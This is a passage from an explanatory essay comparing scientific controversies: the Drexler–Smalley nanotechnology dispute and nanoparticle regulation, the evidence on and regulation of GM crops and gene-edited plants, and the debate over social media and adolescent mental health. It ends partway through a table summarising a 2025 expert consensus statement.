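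The dispute depended on how long that list was. If it is long, Drexler's factories are an engineering problem, and if it is very short, they are a fantasy. Experiments could answer this question of degree, but neither man had them. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how reactions go wrong. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but it is much easier for a design to survive criticism on paper than to work in a laboratory.

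In the last letter, Smalley also worried that talk of self-copying nanobots was frightening children. He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, and nearly half of the thirty best essays they wrote for the visit assumed that such nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast, or with how many errors. Neither man had conceded, and Smalley had died in 2005.

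### Drexler sets grey goo aside

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper saying that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines. They argued that a desktop factory with tiny fixed parts would be simpler and more efficient, and no more mobile than a printer, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. In his article that month Drexler called grey goo an "obsolete distraction".

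Drexler's retraction was narrower than it sounded. He still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. His letters to Smalley had described factories that could build more factories, so he was ruling out only machines that roamed about and fed on their surroundings. His argument also relied on incentives, so it offers little comfort about someone who wants to do harm. He thought the main danger was deliberate misuse, including weapons that did not copy themselves. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology but, two sentences later, that such weapons were a far more serious danger.

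He also regretted the name. If he had called the scenario "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", he wrote, fewer people would have heard of it.

### From self-copying machines to fine particles

Other critics were already more concerned with products on sale. In *The Big Down* (2003), the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, treated nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing separately. It asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, and it wanted no molecular manufacturing, even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it. Scientific American's *Nanotech*, a report on the campaign, described the demand as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which shows how easily the two were confused.

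The complaint about particles was easy to check. In April 2003 the ETC Group (2003) reported that sunscreens, including some for infants, already contained nanoparticles. Regulators did not test the nano-sized version of a substance they had already approved in larger grains. That was a real gap, because a material can behave differently at that size.

In Britain the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big companies, alleged that he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. If so, the plan failed. In the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the joint working group saw many benefits but called for public debate, urgent research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and regulation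 to control exposure. It described nanoparticles as a small part of the field. It also considered grey goo, and found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying machines in the foreseeable future.

Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the critics. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, called it a "welcome dose of common sense" at a time when scare stories appeared almost weekly. The group had taken a middle position on particles, between a moratorium and leaving manufacturers alone. It had given officials a reason to stop worrying about assemblers for the time being, but had not answered Drexler's arguments about chemistry.

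### What regulators have learned about particles

According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the European Commission reviewed its rules in 2012 and concluded that some nanomaterials may be toxic and others not, as with ordinary chemicals, so regulators should assess each one separately. In Greens/EFA's *Commission only commits to nano-steps on nanomaterials regulation* (2012), Carl Schlyter, a spokesman for the Greens in the European Parliament, complained that the Commission was dismissing changes to the law that were plainly needed.

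Some rules changed anyway. Cosmetics labels in the European Union (EU) must now carry the word "nano" beside nano-sized ingredients. Since 2020, companies that register substances under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, have had to supply specific data on nano-sized forms. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025), many registrations still lack full data on what the particles are and how they behave, and there are too few standard test methods suited to such particles.

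Findings so far differ by material. The OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a survey by an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records the strongest warning. That warning came in October 2024, when the EU classified certain multi-walled carbon nanotubes, those at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long, as presumed human carcinogens and as harmful to organs after repeated exposure. Asbestos is dangerous because its fibres are also long, thin and durable. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring, as a food additive, but approved an iron compound for supplements, the first nanomaterial allowed under its rules for novel foods.

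Exposure matters as much as toxicity. Researchers in Austria, working for a nanotube manufacturer, found that shredding lithium-ion batteries for recycling released nanotubes into the air. The concentrations were below the recommended American limit of one microgram per cubic metre, but they tested only at laboratory scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed almost 300 notices for new nanoscale materials since 2005. Because it has little data on them, it usually permits production on conditions, such as that workers wear protective equipment and that nothing is released into rivers or the air.

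Specialists and lawmakers are still arguing over the rules. The National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) described heated discussions in April about proposals to simplify the EU's law on cosmetics. In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to keep requiring companies to notify the authorities about nanomaterials in cosmetics, but with a shorter waiting period, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*.

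### Did engagement calm the public, or did nobody notice?

Andrew Maynard, a physicist who studied airborne particles and advised on the risks of nanotechnology in the 2000s, attributes the fading alarm to deliberate effort. He and a co-author recalled in The Conversation that people in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. There were protests, and extremists carried out bombings aimed at nanotechnology researchers. The field responded by consulting critics and outsiders early, forming partnerships and agreeing on standards. In 2003 the US Congress wrote broad participation into the law that funded the research. Maynard and his co-author believe this work let the technology thrive.

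Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, remembers events differently. In *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018), she observed that the outcry academics had expected never came, and that the hype of 2003 to 2006 fizzled out. She left open whether this happened despite the public engagement or because of it, but noted that public awareness had never risen much. A poll for the 2004 British report found that only 29 percent of people had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer any definition of it.

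Both explanations predict a quiet public, so the lack of alarm can't show which is right. If countries that held few consultations were just as calm, engagement probably made little difference. Surveys that followed the same people through the decade would show whether worry rose and then fell as they learned about safeguards, or never rose at all. Synthetic biology, Nerlich's other example, is a poor test because it too had engagement programmes and little public debate. People's reactions to bad news, such as a cancer classification, would be a better test. If engagement built trust, people who knew about the safeguards should take such news more calmly than people who did not.

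On present evidence, indifference explains more of the public's calm than engagement does. Most people had never heard of nanotechnology, so consultations could hardly have reassured them, and in one experiment information about it divided people instead of reassuring them. Engagement might still have worked indirectly, by satisfying the campaigners who could have raised the alarm, but the Greens were still complaining in 2012 and no mass protest followed. The calm may not need a special explanation. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Maynard said that most of the time the public "don't care" about new technologies and that genetic modification was a very unusual exception. But engagement probably did shape how officials and companies handled particles, since those specialists have spent two decades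 on standards and test methods.

### An abandoned question

The dispute over self-copying machines ended in what Beauchamp called natural death, meaning that people stopped asking about them. Nobody showed that the experts' opinions had converged.

The dispute about particles has gone better. It involves hundreds of questions of degree, which toxicologists are slowly answering one material at a time. But the finding that some nanomaterials are toxic concerns a different question, so it is not a middle view between Joy's fear and Drexler's hopes.

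The years without an assembler are evidence against Joy's timetable. They are weaker evidence against the possibility of building one, because few people seem to have tried. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that assemblers were infeasible had held back American work. Nor are those years evidence of how dangerous a self-copying machine would be if somebody built one, and that danger was what had frightened Joy.

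## Why are genetically modified crops still disputed?

Critics of genetically modified crops found a large audience, unlike critics of nanotechnology. Thirty years after farmers began planting these crops on a large scale, some governments still ban them and courts still hear cases about them. The crops are made by gene splicing, which most biologists had stopped fearing by about 1980, and people with diabetes inject insulin from modified microbes with little protest. On food safety, most specialists now hold a view close to that of the original enthusiasts, but the public has not come to share it, and government rules differ by region.

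### From the laboratory to the field

To make a genetically modified (GM) crop, scientists insert DNA, often from another species, into plant cells and grow whole plants from those cells. The first GM crop sold as food was FlavrSavr, a tomato that stayed firm for longer, which went on sale in 1994. According to *Promoting biotechnology applications in China through effective biosafety education and communication*, the sale of this tomato and the planting of other GM crops outdoors revived worldwide concern about gene splicing.

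The evidence that reassured biologists in the 1970s was little help in judging genetically modified crops. The K-12 bacterium was safe partly because it could hardly survive outside a laboratory, but crops have to thrive in fields. Their pollen can reach wild relatives, and millions of people may eat them.

Seed ownership also changed, because companies could patent seeds and forbid farmers to save them for the next year. Monsanto, an American firm, sold both the weedkiller glyphosate and crops that survived it, so many critics saw the technology as a way for one company to control farming.

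Shoppers gained little that they could notice from genetically modified crops. According to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), only two kinds of modification have spread widely. One lets a crop survive a weedkiller. The other adds genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so the plant makes a protein that destroys the gut of certain insects. By 2015 farmers were growing crops with one or both traits on about 12 percent of the world's cropland. Both traits mainly help the farmer, while the soya in the shop looks and tastes the same as before. Shoppers who expect no benefit from the modification have reason to refuse even a very small risk.

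Shipments of American GM soya arrived in Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with BSE, a brain disease of cattle. Officials had insisted for years that the beef was safe, so their assurances about GM food carried less weight.

In 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai told British television viewers that GM potatoes had harmed his rats. No company ever sold these potatoes. The Royal Society set up a working group, which asked six independent reviewers to assess the work. *Advocacy Science* reports that the group found no convincing evidence of harm and criticised the design of the experiments and the use of statistics. *The Lancet* published some of the results anyway. Its editor, Richard Horton, said that publication did not vindicate Pusztai, and that scientists could not criticise the results properly until they had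 seen them.

### What the safety reviews found

According to *Response to issues on GM agriculture in Africa*, the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had concluded by 2011 that there was no scientific evidence of substantial harm to health. The most thorough review came from the US National Academies in May 2016. A committee of 20 people from several disciplines examined almost 900 publications, mostly about maize, soya and cotton, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments.

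The committee found no good evidence that eating these foods had harmed anyone. Animals that ate GM feed were as healthy as those that did not, and farm livestock were as healthy after GM feed became common as they were before. GM crops differed in chemical make-up from their closest conventional relatives, but the differences were within the range found among ordinary varieties.

The committee also tried to check for slow effects on people. North Americans have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe have eaten very little. If such food caused a common disease, rates in the two regions should have diverged. The committee found no such pattern for cancer. Coeliac disease and autism had risen in much the same way in the United States and Britain, and the committee found no link between GM food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies.

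Comparing whole countries in this way can reveal a large effect but might miss a small one, and the committee acknowledged several sources of bias in the data. It also criticised the standard animal tests for using so few animals that they can miss real differences. It found no evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier than their conventional counterparts, but it cautioned that any new food, modified or not, could have subtle effects that nobody detects. This conclusion is weaker than "GM food is safe", but much closer to that claim than to the fears of the 1990s.

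The committee's findings on farming lay between the claims of the two camps. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton. In parts of the American Midwest, the European corn borer, once a serious pest, became so rare that even farmers who did not plant Bt maize benefited. Weedkiller use also fell, but the drop mostly did not last, and in many places weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate. Bt crops reduced losses where pests were severe, but the growth rate of American yields did not change noticeably after farmers adopted GM varieties.

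The health effects of glyphosate remained in dispute. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, and the European Food Safety Authority then concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Farmers also use glyphosate on other crops, but the disagreement over it easily becomes an argument about GM crops.

### The scientists who deny a consensus

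*No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015) is a joint statement that more than 300 people had signed by December 2013. It claims that the evidence on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is too scarce and contradictory for anyone to call them either safe or unsafe.

Hilbeck and colleagues argued that many feeding studies were too short to detect long-term harm, and that companies with a stake in the crops had paid for or carried out much of the research. Some developers also supplied seed only to scientists who signed contracts giving the company control over publication. Hilbeck and colleagues dismissed the claim that Americans had eaten trillions of GM meals without ill effects, because North American shops did not label GM food, so nobody could tell who had eaten it. They also pointed out that 166 governments had ratified the Cartagena Protocol,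 a treaty that allows countries to take precautions against GM organisms.

The treaty is weak evidence, because governments can agree to check every new crop without disagreeing about the crops they have already checked. The argument about unlabelled meals is stronger, but the National Academies partly answered it a year later by comparing countries, which does not require knowing what each person ate. The complaint about funding is fair and affects how much weight each study deserves.

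Sánchez and Parrott (2017), in *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, examined the studies that critics cite most. They found 35, fewer than 5 percent of all published safety studies, and reported serious flaws in them. Nine came from an Italian group that fed animals GM soya without measuring its isoflavones, compounds that resemble female sex hormones and vary greatly between soya varieties. In another study, mice ate maize containing 1,300 micrograms per kilogram of a mould toxin, above the permitted maximum of 750. In a study of pigs, researchers judged stomach inflammation by how red the lining looked. Severe redness was more common in the pigs that ate GM feed, but mild and moderate redness was more common in the others.

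The most famous of the 35 studies is by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues, who reported tumours in rats that ate GM maize. The original journal retracted the paper, and *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished it in 2014. The same journal also published the statement by Hilbeck and colleagues. Sánchez and Parrott objected that Séralini's groups of rats were too small and that the strain was unsuitable.

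Sánchez and Parrott looked for flaws only in studies that reported harm, and Sánchez worked for a Chilean industry association. The National Academies committee also judged many feeding studies poorly designed, and would presumably have found faults in some that supported safety. But Sánchez and Parrott counted 698 studies that supported safety, and 406 of them had no financial or professional conflict of interest. Even if the rest were worthless, those 406 would outnumber the 35 that reported harm by more than eleven to one.

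Hilbeck and colleagues think that nobody can make a blanket statement about the safety of all GM organisms. The National Academies committee, on the other side, also refused to make sweeping statements about GM crops, partly because future traits may behave differently from the two in wide use. The two sides disagree over whether the evidence is good enough to call the crops already on sale safe. Most specialists think it is, and the dissenters have not shown that eating them causes a particular harm.

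### Has the public come closer to the scientists?

In January 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the views of a sample of American adults with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 88 percent of the scientists said GM foods were safe to eat, against 37 percent of the public. The 51-point gap was wider than the gaps on climate change and compulsory vaccination. The scientists came from every field, so the 88 percent figure does not measure the opinion of toxicologists or plant geneticists.

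American opinion did not move towards the scientists in the next few years. Pew found that the share of adults who considered GM foods worse for health than other foods rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 49 percent in 2018. In a survey of twenty countries and territories over the winter of 2019–20, a median of 48 percent thought GM foods unsafe, 13 percent thought them safe, and 37 percent said they did not know enough to judge. This last group should not count as holding a middle view, because they gave no estimate of the danger.

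Opinion elsewhere was also mostly wary. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* cites a 2016 survey in China in which 47 percent held a negative view and nearly 14 percent believed GM technology was a form of bioterrorism aimed at their country. In Poland that year, over 60 percent opposed the production and sale of GM food.

The European trend is harder to read because the surveys asked different questions. In the EU's Eurobarometer survey of 2010, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and in another survey that year 66 percent said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019 only 27 percent chose GM ingredients as one of their main concerns about food, but that survey asked people to pick a few concerns from a list, so someone worried about GM food could still have chosen pesticides and antibiotics instead. Europeans may have become less preoccupied with GM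 food, but we can't tell from these figures whether they have changed their minds about the danger.

People with strong views may be especially hard to persuade. In 2019 Philip Fernbach, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, and colleagues published a study of more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany. Participants rated how well they understood GM food and then took a quiz on general science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the higher they rated their understanding and the lower they scored. The researchers found a similar pattern for opposition to gene therapy but not for climate change denial.

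This result helps explain why leaflets about genetics seldom settle the dispute, since people who think they already understand the subject have little reason to read them. But the quiz did not test what participants knew about seed prices, patents or weedkillers, and someone can oppose GM crops because of Monsanto's business without knowing much genetics. A philosopher writing in Issues in Science and Technology recalled a food cooperative in Indiana where academic biologists shared the other members' dislike of industrial farming but disagreed with them about GM food. In this account, people arguing about safety are partly arguing about how to organise farming.

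Campaign groups gave the public little reason to consider a middle view. Mandel studied 28 American groups that campaigned on GM products and counted the risks and benefits each listed in its own literature. Twenty-three listed only risks or only benefits. Greenpeace, for example, listed 12 risks and no benefits, while the Council for Biotechnology Information listed 22 benefits and no risks. Only two groups listed equal numbers of each.

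### Rules that went separate ways

Before a company can sell a GM crop in the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority must assess its safety and the member states vote on it. They often fail to reach the required majority for or against, and the European Commission then decides. Since 2015, member states have also been able to forbid their farmers to grow an approved crop, without proving that it is dangerous. According to *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems*, 19 of 27 European countries have full or partial bans.

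European bans on growing GM crops do not stop imports. Farmers there feed their animals large amounts of GM soya from the Americas, and EU law does not require labels on the resulting meat and milk. A government can therefore please voters who dislike GM crops without raising the price of pork. This arrangement is stable, but it does not depend on agreement about the risk.

In the United States, farmers were allowed to grow the crops, and the dispute was mainly about labels. The National Academies committee saw no health reason for compulsory labelling, but said the decision involved value choices that technical assessments could not settle. Two months later, in July 2016, President Obama signed a law that required companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients and overrode a stricter law in Vermont. Disclosure became compulsory in 2022, but it could be a code that shoppers had to scan,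 and the first rules exempted highly refined ingredients in which tests could detect no modified DNA. The food industry avoided having to comply with differing state laws, and campaigners got a national label, though many of them thought it a poor one. The dispute reached closure by negotiation, without either side having to change its mind about safety.

Golden Rice, announced in 2000, was meant to answer the complaint that GM food does nothing for the people who eat it. It makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of that vitamin blinds and kills young children in poor countries. *From disagreements to dialogue*, a study of the academic debate, describes 17 articles whose authors often declared the rice safe without qualification and mentioned no concerns about it. One of them called the delay in its release a "silent holocaust". Critics preferred vitamin supplements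 and more varied diets. Some researchers blamed much of the delay on poor yields in early field trials rather than on protesters.

In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals, citing conflicting scientific views, revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine, and ordered a halt until government agencies could show the crops were safe. Under the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act against a possible danger before it is proven, a few dissenting scientists can have great influence, because a court may need only to find that experts disagree. *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems* applies similar reasoning to trade, arguing that preferential agreements could exclude GM products for as long as there is no consensus on their risks.

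Mexico now allows GM maize in food but forbids planting it. In February 2023 it banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and planned to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States, which sells Mexico large quantities of GM maize, complained under the two countries' trade agreement with Canada. In December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based the measures on a proper risk assessment. Mexico withdrew them, and in March 2025 it amended its constitution to forbid the planting of GM maize. People first domesticated maize in Mexico, and many Mexicans see its native varieties as part of their heritage. Evidence about toxicity has little bearing on their wish to protect those varieties.

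### Is gene editing producing a middle position?

Newer techniques have blurred the line between GM crops and other plants. CRISPR, first described as an editing tool in 2012, can change a single letter of a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign gene behind. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that its co-inventor Jennifer Doudna compared it to a surgeon's scalpel, while others have likened the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer. Breeders have long produced similar changes by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and selecting useful mutants, and most countries count the results as conventional plants. In 2018, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from the new editing methods fell under EU GMO legislation.

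On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a law that divides edited plants into two categories. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, they treat the plants as conventional. Their seed packets must be labelled, but food made from them need not be. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Transgenic plants, which carry genes from species they could not breed with, stay under the old rules.

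Parliament also insisted on an exception. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the change. These two traits dominate existing GM crops. The law therefore relaxes the rules mostly for products that have not yet caused much argument, and leaves the dispute over existing GM crops unchanged.

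This policy lies between the two extremes, since it neither exempts all edited plants nor treats them all as GMOs. But opinions about the risks have not converged. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that six member states voted against the text in April and three abstained. Austria objected that skipping a risk assessment for category 1 violated the precautionary principle, and asked how organic farmers could avoid unlabelled products without heavy costs. Hungary objected that the law sorts plants by the number and type of changes in their DNA and ignores their new traits and the risks these might pose. The National Academies committee had also wanted regulators to look at traits, but to limit testing to plants with new and possibly hazardous characteristics, whereas Hungary wanted scientists to assess every edited plant.

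Slovakia, which had voted against the law, challenged it in the Court of Justice in September. German organic breeders sued separately in the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. SAFE (2026), a European consumer group that supports the Slovak case, says the case relies on the 2018 ruling that edited plants are GMOs. That argument looks weak by itself, because the judges in 2018 were interpreting legislation that the EU has since changed. Slovakia may have a better chance if it can show that the new law breaks a higher rule, such as the precautionary principle in the EU's treaties.

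Scientists have also divided again, partly along the old lines. The Slovak Academy of Sciences supported the law, while ENSSER, the network that organised the 2013 statement against a consensus on GM safety, called for its withdrawal in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation*. In England, which permits the sale of some gene-edited food without special labels, a High Court judge ruled in June that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their powers to require labelling and tracing (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). The court was due to consider a remedy in November.

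European policy has still changed considerably. Eight years after the Court of Justice placed edited plants under the GMO rules, most EU governments voted to exempt some of them. That brings official policy closer to the view of most plant scientists, but it is little evidence of what shoppers think, since they have had hardly any contact with these foods. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply only from 17 July 2028.

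Some of the plants in development would benefit consumers directly, such as wheat with less gluten. If people rejected GM soya mainly because they gained nothing from it, they should be more willing to accept this wheat. If they distrusted the companies behind the soya, they may not be, because the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms that firms can patent edited plants, with safeguards meant to keep seed affordable. Sales alone will not show clearly which explanation is right, since food from category 1 plants needs no label and many shoppers will not know they are buying it.

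## Has the dispute over social media and young people's mental health narrowed?

The positions on social media are almost the reverse of those on GM food, where most specialists agree and much of the public does not believe them. Most parents in surveys, and a growing number of governments, have concluded that social media harms young people, while researchers still argue about how much harm it does and whether it explains the decline in teenagers' mental health. Since about 2019 researchers have come closer to agreeing on whether that decline is real, but their disagreement about its cause has hardly narrowed.

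### What each camp claims

The psychologist Jean Twenge raised the alarm in 2017, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt brought it to a mass audience with his 2024 bestseller, *The Anxious Generation*. They argue that depression, anxiety and self-harm rose in many Western countries because teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones in the early 2010s. They think heavy users suffer most, girls suffer more than boys, and the damage is worst around puberty. Haidt also blames overprotective parents and the loss of unsupervised play.

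Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, divide the argument into two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts a young person at substantially higher risk. They say it does, and they include direct harms such as bullying, sexual extortion and contact with predators, which they say no researcher disputes. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The "historical trends question" is whether the arrival of social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness. They think it "highly plausible" that it did, but admit that this is harder to prove.

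The best-known sceptics are the psychologists Candice Odgers, Andrew Przybylski and Amy Orben. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Odgers argued that where social media use and depression are linked over time, the reason is that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently. Odgers also called for considerable reforms to the platforms and described "a generation in crisis", but denied that social media had caused the crisis and warned that bans could backfire.

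Przybylski and three colleagues took a harder line the same year, writing that most scholars had reached a consensus that concerns about general social media use "don't seem warranted". They also asked whether it would be prudent to stop funding the search for harm. Researchers at one extreme argue that social media is a substantial cause of an epidemic of mental illness, while those at the other argue that its average effect is close to zero.

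### One correlation, two readings

The sceptics' most famous number comes from a 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Digital technology use explained 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knowing how long a teenager spends on screens would therefore barely improve a guess about how the teenager feels.

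Haidt and Rausch object that such figures blend television with Instagram, boys with girls, and depression with vaguer measures of well-being. Their best example is an analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock of Stanford University and colleagues. It found an overall correlation of 0.01 between social media use and well-being, but correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. The criticism is fair because Hancock's team calculated the separate figures for depression and anxiety itself, so nobody had to search for a favourable subgroup.

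Even a correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3 percent of the variation, but a correlation that small can accompany a large difference in risk. Imagine 1,000 girls, of whom 200 are heavy users. If 30 percent of the heavy users and 15 percent of the others are depressed, there are 60 cases among the heavy users and 120 among the others. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then about 0.16, which explains about 2.4 percent of the variation. A sceptic could cite that figure and Haidt could cite the doubled risk, and both would be correct. If social media caused the whole difference, reducing heavy users' use to the others' level would prevent 30 of the 180 cases, or one in six. If the difference arose only because depressed girls go online more, it would prevent none.

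Real survey results resemble this example. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. The two camps largely agree on the size of that association but disagree about its cause.

Researchers can try to learn whether heavy social media use or poor mental health comes first by following the same people over time. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They also cite analyses of a large American study of adolescent brain development in which rising use came before depression, while earlier disorders did not predict later use. Odgers had cited the same brain study as showing no drastic changes from digital technology. A later study of some 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged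 11 to 14, found that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later. Following people over time still cannot rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home that begins between two surveys and leads to both more scrolling and more sadness.

### Trends and natural experiments

The alarmed camp's case began with the timing. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, the international school survey. Loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of 35 countries. Smartphones spread in those years, but much else changed too. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) points out that American teenage suicides began rising around 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones, and that economic conditions have plausibly done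 harm as well. Odgers cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being.

Natural experiments offer better evidence, because they use differences in access that people did not choose. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had just received it with students at colleges still waiting. Mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another), or roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The design also captures the effect of nearly everyone on a campus joining at once. But the subjects were college students rather than 13-year-olds, and early Facebook was a website they used on a computer to look up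 classmates.

Other economists have studied the arrival of fast broadband, assuming that it greatly increased social media use. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States all found that mental health worsened, especially among young people and women, using measures that ranged from surveys to hospital diagnoses and suicides. Haidt and Rausch found one contrary study, in which American broadband between 2000 and 2008 was associated with better health and fewer suicides. The researchers attributed this mainly to stronger local economies. It is hard to tell how much of broadband's effect comes from social media, because broadband also brings games, pornography and late-night video. A family could reasonably conclude from these studies that fast internet is bad for some teenagers, but not which part of it is responsible.

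### What happens when people cut down

In trials, researchers ask some volunteers to use less social media for a few weeks and compare their moods with those of volunteers who carry on as usual. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 such studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. A later analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression and 0.28 in anxiety.

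Part of the gap comes from how long the trials lasted. When researchers reanalysed Ferguson's data, breaks of less than a week made people feel slightly worse, perhaps because they missed the apps, while longer breaks made them feel better, with an effect size of 0.156. An effect size of 0.19 means that the average person who cut down was better off than about 58 percent of those who didn't, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Ferguson's average corresponds to about 54 percent.

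Haidt and Rausch argue that shifts of this size matter a lot across a population. On a common well-being scale, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is 7, and a score below 41 indicates probable depression. On a bell curve, about 7.7 percent of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a point and a half, only about 5 percent would fall below 41, which is a third fewer people. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the benefit measured in volunteers lasts and reaches everyone equally, including the most depressed. Many of the people counted as recovered would have moved from just below 41 to just above it.

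Participants also know whether they have given up social media, and many have heard that it is bad for them, which could bias their answers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised a version of this objection to its own 2020 trial, in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Internal documents that emerged in a lawsuit in 2025 show that Meta called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative". The objection is reasonable, though it applies to every trial of this kind, and if Meta took it seriously, it could have designed a better test.

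Felton, who does not fully endorse Haidt's theory, explains how social media could have a large effect on a generation even though trials find small ones. The trials test quitting for a few weeks after years of use, whereas the theory is about the effects of joining and then using the apps for years. Most importantly, a girl who quits alone still has friends who organise their lives on Instagram, so she loses the benefits of the app while living in the culture it created. In a study of American college students, the average participant wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but would have paid to take part if most others on campus gave the apps up too.

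This argument weakens the sceptics' use of the trials but isn't evidence for the other side. Long abstinence could also have less effect than short abstinence if people get used to it. Felton suggests trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to cut down together, which would test something much closer to what the two camps disagree about.

### The 2025 expert statement

In 2025 a team led by Valerio Capraro, of the University of Milan-Bicocca, and Jay Van Bavel, of New York University, tried to measure what researchers agree on. *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues) describes their Delphi process, in which experts answer surveys separately and organisers revise the text between rounds. The team took 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation*, and Haidt and Rausch helped word them. More than 120 researchers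 from 11 disciplines took part and suggested 1,400 references. In the first survey they said whether they believed each claim, and in up to three more rounds they rated the accuracy of a summary of the evidence for each claim.

| Claim from the book | Final summary of the evidence | Experts who rated the summary accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' mental health in the US has declined over two decades | There is evidence that it has | 99.2% |
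| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | It can cause some sleep problems; sleep deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | The strength and even the direction of any effect probably depend on the person and setting | 96.7% |
| A minimum age of 16 for accounts would help | The evidence is insufficient to support or challenge this | 93.7% |
| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | Correlational evidence is preliminary; experiments are almost absent | 92.2% |

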